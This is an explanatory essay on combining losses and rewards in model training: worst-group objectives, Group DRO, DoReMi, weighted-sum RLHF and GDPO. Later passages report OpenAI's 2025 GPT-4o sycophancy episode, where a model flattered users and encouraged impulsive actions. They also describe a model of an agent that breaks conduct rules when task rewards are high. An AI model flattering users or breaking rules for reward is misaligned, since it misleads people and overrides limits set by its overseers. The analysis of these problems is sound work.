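The worst-group rule can also be harsh, because it counts only the loss of whichever group is worst served. Suppose a third model has a loss of 0.19 for everybody. Under this rule it ranks above Model 2, because 0.19 is less than 0.20, even though the loss is 0.03 higher for each member of the larger group and only 0.01 lower for each member of the smaller group.

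### Harsanyi's argument for adding up welfare

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known theoretical argument for adding up people's welfare, and it has nothing to do with computation. He imagined an observer who judges which prospects are better for a society. He assumed that the observer and each person rank risky prospects consistently enough to be maximizing the expected value of some utility function, and that the observer is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in the society is. Harsanyi proved that the observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

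The second assumption makes the observer's utility depend only on the individuals' utilities, and the first makes that dependence linear. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person a utility halfway between those of the two outcomes. The observer's utility must also be halfway between, which rules out nonlinear formulas such as a product or a minimum.

Some economists reject the assumption about the observer. In 1967 Peter Diamond considered a benefit that only one of two people can have. Under a sum with equal weights, tossing a coin for the benefit and simply giving it to the first person are equally good, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

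Even if the theorem is accepted, it does not justify the averaged loss. Harsanyi's sum has one term per person, but the averaged loss has one term per example, so somebody who contributes a thousand recordings counts a thousand times and somebody who contributes none does not count. The theorem also does not determine the weights. Equal weights require a further premise, that the observer should treat people alike on a common scale of welfare, and that premise has nothing to do with how much data each person supplied.

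Harm also need not be proportional to loss. Occasional mistakes by a speech recognizer are a nuisance, but constant mistakes make it useless, so harm might grow with the square of a person's loss. With harm measured this way, if everyone in a group has that group's average loss, the average harm is 0.045 under Model 1 and 0.027 under Model 2. A sum of welfare over people then favours Model 2, even without giving priority to the worst off. The averaged loss agrees with an equally weighted sum only if everyone affected supplies the same amount of data and harm rises in proportion to loss, at the same rate for everyone.

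### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on its current users' data. In their model, the fraction of a group's users who stay falls as the group's loss rises, and a fixed number of new users arrive in each round:

users next round = users now × retention(loss) + new users

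A badly served group shrinks, which lowers its weight in the next averaged loss, so the retrained model may serve it even worse.

An equal split between two groups of users can be fragile whether a system chooses the mean or the median. Suppose half of the users need the answer −1, half need the answer 1, and the system must give everybody the same number. Minimizing the average squared error gives the mean, 0, which serves both groups equally. If the first group becomes slightly larger, the answer moves towards −1, and more of the second group leave. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that when retention falls exponentially with squared error, any small disturbance eventually destroys the balance. Minimizing the average absolute error is worse, because the best answer, the median, jumps to −1 as soon as the first group is in the majority, and no pattern of retention can make the equal split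 stable. Minimizing the worst-group loss gives 0 whatever the sizes of the groups.

They also simulated a classifier that began with high accuracy on two groups of equal size. With the averaged loss, chance fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, and in most runs its accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. A method that guards against the worst case kept accuracy at about 80 per cent.

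That method needs no group labels. It ignores every example whose loss ℓ is below a threshold η and minimizes the average of (ℓ − η)² over the rest. With a suitable threshold, this minimizes an upper bound on the loss of every group above a chosen size, whoever belongs to it. But the bound can be loose, because examples with high losses may be noise or sabotage instead of a neglected minority. Hashimoto and colleagues called the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the people it protects may not be those who have historically suffered discrimination.

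For a test with people, they built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. Each system predicted the next word from the previous one. The team trained five systems with the averaged loss and five with the worst-case method, varying the African-American share of the tweets from 10 to 90 per cent. In each of 1,000 sessions, a paid online worker retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with a system's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

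The worst-case method raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70 to 85 per cent, but slightly lowered both for Standard American English. These figures come partly from a simulation, because running a live service would have cost too much. Hashimoto and colleagues instead fed the survey answers into their model of departing users. They also assigned the dialects, so a worker who retyped tweets in African-American English did not necessarily speak it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the objective changes how well a system serves a dialect more strongly than it supports the predicted number of users who would leave.

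Under the worst-case method, satisfaction and retention were unexpectedly higher for the minority dialect than for the majority dialect. Written comments suggested that users valued help with slang more than help with common words. The training loss did not capture that difference, which is another reason not to equate loss with harm.

Hashimoto and colleagues linked their objective to Rawls and acknowledged that it is open to the same objections as his minimum rule. Two of these are that the rule is extremely averse to risk and that a utilitarian can already favour the badly off by assuming diminishing returns.

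### Training for the worst-served group

Sagawa and colleagues studied the case where developers do have group labels. Their algorithm, group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), avoids the biased gradient by giving each group g an adjustable weight q_g. The weights add up to 1, and each training step has four parts.

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw one of its training examples.
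2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(aℓ), where ℓ is the model's loss on the example and a is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's weight: θ_new = θ_old − η q_g ∇ℓ.

If two groups each start with a weight of 0.5 and have losses of 0.10 and 0.60, as under Model 1, one update to each weight with a = 1 changes the weights to 0.38 and 0.62. After ten updates at the same losses, the group with the higher loss would have more than 99 per cent of the weight. In practice its loss falls as its weight rises, so the weights keep shifting towards whichever group is worst. At any moment the model is minimizing an ordinary weighted average, and a batch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. The running time is within 5 per cent of that of ordinary training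 for the same number of passes through the data.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a clue that works for most examples misleads the model on the rest. In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite photographs where waterbirds usually appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model must recognize blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives accuracy on the group where it is lowest, with average accuracy in brackets.

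| Benchmark | Averaged loss | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA, hair colour | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

On CelebA, Group DRO gained 41 points for the worst-served group at a cost of two points on average.

The gains depended on how the networks were trained. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1 per cent under both objectives. The networks had fitted almost every training photograph, so the averaged loss and the worst-group loss were both close to zero, and there was no trade-off left to make between groups. The networks failed only on new photographs. The choice of objective made a difference when Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting everything, either by penalizing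 large parameters or by ending training early. With a strong penalty, the network trained on the averaged loss got 40.4 per cent of the worst group right in training and 37.8 per cent on new photographs. With Group DRO, the figures were 93.4 and 86.7 per cent.

### Whether simpler methods do as well

Group DRO's advantage was smaller in later comparisons. Idrissi and colleagues randomly deleted examples until every group was the same size as the smallest one. Across four benchmarks, the average worst-group accuracy was 73.5 per cent for the averaged loss, 78.8 per cent for this subsampling and 80.5 per cent for Group DRO. MultiNLI was again the exception, with Group DRO more than eight points ahead of every other method. Subsampling was about seven times faster than Group DRO.

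Subsampling still minimizes an average, but it weights groups equally instead of by their share of the original data. Its success suggests that developers can often do without directly minimizing the worst group's loss, but not that the usual weights are harmless. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses, there is always a set of fixed group weights for which minimizing the weighted average also minimizes the worst group's loss. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so such weights may not exist, and equal weights are only a guess.

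Careful tuning also greatly improved results with the ordinary averaged loss. After trying 50 combinations of settings, Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7 per cent worst-group accuracy with it on CelebA, compared with 47.8 per cent in the earlier experiments. But they chose among the trained models by worst-group accuracy on a separate set of examples with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the score across the four benchmarks fell by 15.6 points for the averaged loss and 14.9 for Group DRO. So some of the accuracy on the worst-served group came from how they chose which model to keep, much as some of the fairness in Lohaus and colleagues' experiments came from tuning.

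*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) is often cited as evidence that plain averaging works well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on image tasks and tested each on a domain, or kind of image, that was missing from its training data, such as cartoons. No method beat training on the averaged loss by more than one point on average. With settings chosen on the training domains, training on the averaged loss gave 67.0 per cent accuracy and Group DRO gave 65.5 per cent. This result bears only indirectly on whose errors count, because it measures average accuracy on an unfamiliar domain, where a method like Group DRO, which protects the worst group in the training data, has no guarantee.

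In the broadest test of worst-group accuracy, *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. In their hardest setting, developers have no group labels, so methods such as Group DRO can protect only the worst-served class (for instance "diseased" or "healthy"). Training on the averaged loss gave 59.9 per cent worst-group accuracy, compared with 64.5 per cent for Group DRO and 64.3 per cent for balanced resampling. The best method, at 66.2 per cent, trained a network in the ordinary way and then retrained only its final layer on balanced data.

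The results behind those averages varied widely. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7 to 74.7 per cent on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, but lowered it from 68.6 to 67.4 per cent on MIMIC-CXR, another such set. Yang and colleagues found consistent gains when a misleading clue or a rare class caused the problem, little gain when a group was merely scarce in the training data, and none when it was missing.

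They also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share for any class. A model can catch more cases of a rare disease by diagnosing it more often, but a larger share of those diagnoses will then be wrong. Choosing the worst-group loss determines which group's errors count most, but developers still have to decide how to weigh missed cases against false diagnoses.

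### Languages and dialects in language models

The averaged loss remains the usual training objective for large language models, according to *RobustDebias* (2026). These models learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training minimizes the average loss over all tokens. If 95 per cent of the tokens are English and 5 per cent are Swahili, lowering the loss on every English token by 0.06 reduces the average more than lowering it on every Swahili token by 1. A dialect's weight is likewise its share of the tokens, which depends on how much its speakers publish and how much of that the developers collect.

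These shares also depend on how the software splits words into tokens. If it cuts Swahili words into twice as many pieces, the same share of tokens covers half as many sentences.

Developers usually assign a weight to each source of text, such as Wikipedia, books or computer code, and sample accordingly, rather than keep the proportions they find. Xie, Pham and colleagues note in *DoReMi* (2023) that the creators of the Pile, a public collection with 22 sources, set its weights by rules of thumb. Other developers tune the weights on a set of test tasks, which can require training thousands of models.

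DoReMi uses Group DRO to choose the weights. Xie and colleagues first trained a small reference model with 280 million parameters in the ordinary way. They then trained a second model of the same size with Group DRO, treating each source as a group. This step used the excess loss, the amount by which the second model's loss on a text exceeds the reference model's, because a rule based on raw loss would put a lot of weight on text that is hard for any model to predict, with little benefit. Finally, they averaged the group weights over the run, resampled the Pile in those proportions and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on it, using the ordinary averaged loss.

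Across five test tasks, the large model scored an average of 6.5 points higher than one trained with the Pile's own weights, and it matched that model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Choosing the weights took 8 per cent as much computation as training the large model. Loss fell on all 22 sources, including those that received less weight. On the worst-served source, the loss per token fell from 1.71 to 1.46. The original weights were inefficient in this case, since changing them helped the worst-served source without increasing the loss on any other.

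The new weights do not look like a policy of protecting small groups.

| Source | Weight in the Pile | Weight from DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| English Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 10.7% | 0.5% |

The parliamentary proceedings, which contain text in many European languages, barely gained. The weights were also unstable. When Xie and colleagues used small models with 1 billion parameters instead, most of the added weight went to a different collection of web pages. The Group DRO model of that size was worse than an ordinary one on every source, including the worst-served, although its weights still helped train a better model. Xie and colleagues wanted faster training and mentioned fairness only when discussing wider impacts, where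 they suggested that such methods could narrow the gap between majority and minority groups in a dataset.

*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that DoReMi's weights can swing widely during training, so finding a stable mixture may require a large part of the training text and a prohibitive amount of computation. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists many uses of Group DRO in language models, from choosing training text to learning from the preferences of different groups of people, but warns that outliers tend to dominate the worst case. One remedy is to discard some of the examples with the highest losses, but these may include the minority that the method was meant to protect.

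Theory still lags behind these uses. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves guarantees for a single artificial neuron when some training labels are wrong, and leaves the pretraining of language models to future work.

Some developers of data mixtures have gone back to optimizing a total. *TiKMiX* (2025) estimates how much each source would improve a model on each of several validation tasks, then chooses weights to maximize the overall gain, with extra terms that reward balanced improvement and a diverse mixture. Its designers have to decide how much weight to give balance, which a plain average would set to zero.

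All of these methods also depend on how someone defines the groups. DoReMi groups text by source. RobustDebias applies the worst-group objective to groups based on content, so sentences with gendered language form one group and sentences with religious terms form another. Neither method groups text by dialect, so the weight given to a dialect's speakers still depends on how much of their writing each group contains.

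## Adding several rewards together in language-model training

An averaged loss combines errors on different examples. Developers of language models also have to combine different goals. They may want replies that are correct, harmless, short and in a format that other software can read, and they can score each reply on each of these. The usual way to turn the scores into one objective is linear scalarization, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

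R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Here rᵢ(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x on goal i, and wᵢ is that goal's weight. Social media companies rank posts with the same kind of sum.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that most research on RLHF with several goals replaces the single reward with a sum of rewards and otherwise keeps the standard procedure. This approach, called scalarization, is popular because it is simple and scales well, according to Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) in *SURF*. An algorithm written for one reward runs on the sum without modification, and each added goal requires computing only one more score.

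A weighted sum is also convenient for tasks with many steps, because weighting the scores at each step gives the same answer as weighting the totals at the end. An algorithm cannot apply a rule such as "maximize the lower of the two totals" one step at a time, because the total that is lower now may be higher by the end of the task.

### Options that no weights can select

Suppose a model has three possible replies to a prompt. One reward model scores them for helpfulness, another scores them for safety, and the total reward is a weighted sum of the two scores. Only the ratio between the weights affects the ranking, so the weights can be written as w and 1 − w.

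| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

All three replies lie on the Pareto front, since moving from any of them to another lowers at least one score. But no weights select C, because its weighted sum is always 4, while A's is at least 5 when w is 1/2 or more and B's is more than 5 when w is less than 1/2. A rule that picks the reply with the highest minimum score selects C.

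A graph with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other shows the same result. Points with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximizing the sum means sliding that line outwards until it touches the last available reply. C lies behind the line that joins A and B, so the sliding line always passes C before it reaches the last reply. If C scored 6 on both goals, it would lie in front of the line joining A and B, and maximizing the sum would select it for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

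### When a mixture of replies does better

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt. A policy that gives reply A half the time and reply B the other half averages 5 for both helpfulness and safety, which is better than reply C on both goals.

This generalizes to any policy that can randomize freely. Mixing two options can produce any average scores on the straight line between theirs, so the set of achievable averages is convex. Every point on the Pareto front of a convex set has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights, though it may tie with others. So if an option doesn't have the highest weighted sum, even tied, for any choice of weights, some mixture of other options has an average at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one.

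With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of the two tie with a weighted sum of 5. The KL penalty removes such ties. Jiang and colleagues show that when training uses two rewards and this penalty, each choice of weights has exactly one best policy, and varying the weights reaches the whole Pareto front. They count the penalty as part of each goal and assume that the policy can give any probability to any action, which a real network can only approximate.

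Even then, the weights are a poor guide to the result. Suppose only A and B are available, both start with a probability of 50 per cent, and λ is 1. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the probability of A from 50 to 88 per cent, but raising it to 0.7 adds only 10 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues find the same unevenness in experiments, where evenly spaced weights produce clusters of similar policies with large gaps between them.

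Whether the missing option matters depends on what the developer wants. If only average scores count, the mixture of A and B is better than C. But each user sees a single reply, and the mixture gives half of them a useless one and the other half an unsafe one. If every reply must score at least 3 on both goals, only C is acceptable. The missing option also matters when a policy cannot randomize, for example because a company wants its assistant to give everyone the same answer to the same question.

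The KL penalty does not stop training from making C less likely in these cases. Under the penalty, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/λ). If A, B and C start with equal probabilities and λ is 1, training with equal weights lowers the probability of C from 33 to 16 per cent. The probability of C also falls below a third for any other weights and any other λ. If the reward is instead the minimum of the two scores, and λ is still 1, the probability of C rises to 96 per cent. Like the sum, the minimum is a single number, and for one-step tasks like this it is just as easy to compute.

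This distinction helps in judging *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, in which Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) accuse current alignment methods of a "scalar fallacy", the assumption that values add up linearly and can compensate for each other. One of their arguments is that linear scalarization cannot recover policies in the non-convex parts of the Pareto front. This has little force as a claim about average scores if the model can randomize. Their stronger argument is that a high score on one goal can hide a serious violation of another, because a good average does not help the user who receives the violation.

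Bao and colleagues also ran a pilot test of four models on 91 difficult prompts. Only 13.7 per cent of the replies dealt properly with the conflict, disagreement or missing information in the prompt. The test shows a weakness in current models, but not whether weighted sums cause it, because it did not compare models trained with different ways of combining rewards.

### Buying back a loss on one goal

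The main value judgment in a weighted sum is that a large enough gain on one goal can make up for any loss on another. The weights determine how large the gain must be. If safety has three times the weight of helpfulness, a 15-point gain in helpfulness offsets a 5-point loss in safety, whether safety falls from 10 to 5 or from 5 to 0.

Developers can help keep a less important reward from outweighing a more important one by capping it. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes search agents that earn up to 1 point for the accuracy of an answer and a bonus of up to 0.25 for finding useful documents. A completely correct answer therefore always outscores a completely wrong one. But a partly correct answer can still outscore a more accurate one. For example, an answer with an accuracy of 0.4 and the full bonus outscores one with an accuracy of 0.6 and no bonus.

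If the reward for a task has no limit, a valuable enough task can outweigh any rule. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The agent chooses at random, with probabilities given by a logistic function of the difference between the two goals' weighted scores. If obeying the rule has a weighted score of 5, the agent breaks it 2 per cent of the time for a task that scores 1 and 99 per cent of the time for a task that scores 10. Brennan and colleagues prove that the probability of breaking the rule approaches 1 as the task becomes more valuable, even in situations where people never reward breaking it.

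An absolute prohibition would prevent this, but Brennan and colleagues point out that a mistaken prohibition can also do harm. And a model trained to give safety strict priority over helpfulness should refuse a medical question if answering is even slightly less safe than refusing, however useful the answer would be.

### The dispute over scalar reward

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximizing a scalar reward (a single number) could account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They wrote that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of goals, and regarded methods that keep goals separate as solutions to special cases. Other researchers object to any single reward, whether or not it is a weighted sum.

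Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They argued that weighted sums cannot reach every trade-off and that no single number can represent a strict priority of one goal over another. They also argued that an agent that learns about each goal separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change, while an agent that has seen only the combined number has no basis for adapting.

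The objection about trade-offs applies to weighted sums but not to all single numbers, since the minimum of two scores is also a single number. The objection about priorities depends on how finely the more important goal is scored. If safety is either 0 or 1 and helpfulness lies between 0 and 1, the formula 2 × safety + helpfulness always puts safety first, but if safety can take any value between 0 and 1, no formula can do this. The argument about changing priorities is the most practical of the three, because developers revise their priorities and retraining a large model is expensive.

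Sutton hypothesized that all goals amount to maximizing the expected total of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treated a goal as a ranking of prospects, which are probability distributions over possible histories of observations and actions. A reward that depends only on the latest step can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms.

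| Axiom | Requirement | Example of a goal it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other | Treating justice and mercy as impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change their order | Making the lower of two average scores as high as possible |
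| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of disaster, however small, in return for a benefit |
| Temporal indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step | Wanting an action done exactly once, when nothing the agent observes records whether it has already done it |

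The first four axioms are those of expected utility theory. They already guarantee a single reward, but it may depend on the whole history. The fifth axiom removes that dependence.

Independence rules out using the lower of two average scores as the objective, for the same reason that Harsanyi's assumptions ruled out the minimum. The lower average is 0 if the model always gives A or always gives B, and 5 if it gives each half the time. But independence requires the even mixture to be exactly as good as A or B alone.

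*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that are comparable and measurable on a common scale. Some people will find this a reasonable requirement for a rational agent, and others will reject it because they think some values have no common measure.

The five axioms guarantee that one number can represent a goal, but they don't determine how that number depends on helpfulness and safety. For example, a developer could score each reply by the lower of its helpfulness and safety scores and maximize the average, which would satisfy all five axioms in a one-step task. Using a weighted sum therefore needs a separate justification, and researchers usually cite its simplicity.

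### How two chatbot developers combined rewards

Meta used a simple non-linear rule to combine two rewards when training its Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023. Its researchers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They used the safety score for prompts tagged as likely to draw out unsafe replies, and for any reply whose safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, they used the helpfulness score.

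Under this rule, no amount of helpfulness could make up for a safety score below the threshold. Above the threshold, a higher safety score did not increase the reward on ordinary prompts. Someone had to choose the threshold and tag the prompts, but the rule took almost no extra computation because a weighted sum would have needed both scores too. Developers therefore did not have to let one goal fully compensate for another to keep the computation tractable.

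OpenAI had trouble balancing rewards in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, along with changes to the model's memory and its use of recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user ratings sometimes favour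 more agreeable replies, which probably made the problem worse.

Adding a new reward can change which reply scores highest, even if the original reward stays the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the primary reward and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. On the primary reward alone, the honest reply scores 2 points higher. If developers multiply the user ratings by more than 0.4 and add them to the primary reward, the flattering reply has the higher total.

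OpenAI's account is good evidence that the balance between rewards can change a model's character. It is weak evidence that a different kind of formula for combining them would have prevented the problem, because OpenAI did not publish its formula and changed several things at once. A signal that rewards flattery could also cause trouble under many formulas.

OpenAI also let good results outweigh doubts when it decided to release the update. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI later promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when other measurements are good, which limits how far one result can compensate for another in launch decisions. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, complains that OpenAI never promised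 to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

### Adding rewards before normalizing them

The order of the calculations can matter as much as the weights. Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is popular because it is efficient and simple. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model to estimate how good a reply is likely to be. GRPO replaces that model with a comparison between replies. For each question, the language model writes a group of replies, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage:

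advantage = (reply's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before calculating advantages from the totals.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, shows that this order discards information. Its example has two replies and two tests, each worth 1 point. If the totals are 0 and 1, each is 0.5 away from the average and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the distances and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same even though the better reply passed both tests instead of one.

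Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

| Totals of the two replies | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
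| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |

GDPO does not always distinguish between replies that pass different tests. Liu and colleagues give an example with three replies, where the first two pass only one test and the third passes only the other. Each reply's total reward is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0. With equal weights, GDPO also gives them 0 because the two normalized rewards cancel, although Liu and colleagues write that it would give non-zero advantages.

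Normalizing each reward separately also changes how much each goal counts relative to the others. Suppose that 1 reply in a group of 16 passes a hard test and 8 pass an easier one. The standard deviations are 0.25 and 0.52, so under GDPO passing the hard test adds 4 points to a reply's combined advantage and passing the easier one adds 1.9. In a plain sum, both count equally. The relative weight of each goal under GDPO thus depends on how well the other replies in the group do. Favouring the rarer success may be sensible for training, but developers do not choose this when they set the weights.

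Liu and colleagues tested both algorithms on three kinds of task. In the first, small models learned to call software tools with the right inputs and format. Over five runs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but a model trained that way never learned the format.

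The second task rewarded correct answers to math problems and replies of no more than 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, with the share of replies over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
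| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both algorithms made replies much shorter but somewhat less accurate, and accuracy fell less with GDPO. GDPO's advantage was smaller on four other sets of problems, where GRPO was sometimes ahead by up to 0.9 points for the two larger models. In the third task, which combined three rewards for writing code, the two algorithms solved about the same number of problems, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and overlong replies.

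Liu and colleagues rewarded models for both correctness and brevity. A short reply is easier to produce than a correct one, and the models learned to be brief within about 100 training steps, while their accuracy fell. The researchers tried to prioritize correctness by reducing the weight on length. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many replies exceeded the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 clearly relaxed the constraint. Weights chosen to reflect priorities may therefore be a poor guide to what a model will do when one goal is much easier than another.

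Results were better with a conditional reward, which gives a reply the point for length only if its answer is also correct. With GDPO and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, which is higher than before training, though 12.3 per cent of replies now exceeded the limit. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent, and 29.2 per cent of replies were too long. Since both rewards are either 0 or 1, the condition amounts to multiplying them, which adds almost no computation.

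Other researchers soon adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train models that improve prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for an agent that answers questions by searching.

### Whether more complicated methods help

Simple sums have done well in comparisons outside reinforcement learning. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Vitaly Kurin and colleagues, 2022) found that when networks were trained on several tasks at once, adding up the losses, with standard techniques to stabilize training, did about as well as specialized methods. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Derrick Xin and colleagues, 2022) found that weighted sums with well-chosen weights matched newer algorithms.

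Yuzheng Hu and colleagues (2023) showed theoretically that linear scalarization is inherently limited in finding solutions that balance several goals, as Li and colleagues summarize the result. The proof concerns simple linear networks, where the model may be too small to serve every task well. A restricted class of policies like this is one of the conditions under which the geometric argument applies, so the theorem is compatible with the two favourable comparisons.

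Chebyshev scalarization is a well-known non-linear alternative. It takes the best value of every goal as an ideal point, multiplies an option's shortfall on each goal by that goal's weight, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If the ideal is 10 on both goals and both weights are 1/2, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for replies A and B and 3 for reply C, so the rule picks C.

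In practice the rule is less reliable. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested it in a simple game in which a submarine can collect a nearby treasure quickly or a richer one after a longer trip. The game has ten best trade-offs. With 11 settings of the weights, linear scalarization found only the two extremes and Chebyshev scalarization found three trade-offs. Pareto Q-learning, which tracks many trade-offs at once, found nine.

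Linear scalarization did better in a second game, which had three goals and far more possible situations. Shah and Jeewa compared the methods by hypervolume, which measures how large a region of score combinations a set of solutions matches or beats. Linear scalarization scored 71.4 and Chebyshev scalarization 49. Pareto Q-learning handled trade-offs best but scaled worst. It could not run on this game because it stores separate values for every action in every situation.

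Smoother versions of the Chebyshev rule have a similar weakness. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one in *GraphAllocBench* to train agents that allocate a simulated city's resources. They describe it as more robust than weighted sums when the Pareto front has dents, but their agents still struggled when the front also had gaps.

Another approach changes the strength of the rewards during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematical problems accurately, briefly and clearly. One of its methods keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, using a larger factor whenever the latest version of the model reaches a new best trade-off among these goals.

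Lu and colleagues justify changing the weights partly by observing that goals differ in difficulty. A fixed weight keeps pushing the model toward a goal it has nearly reached, much as the length reward did in the NVIDIA experiments. This argument is better than their other one, that fixed weights cannot reach dents in the Pareto front and that the relation between a model's parameters and its scores is highly non-convex. Such a relation does not by itself put dents in the set of achievable averages, as the analysis by Jiang, Huang and Chen shows for the KL-penalized case.

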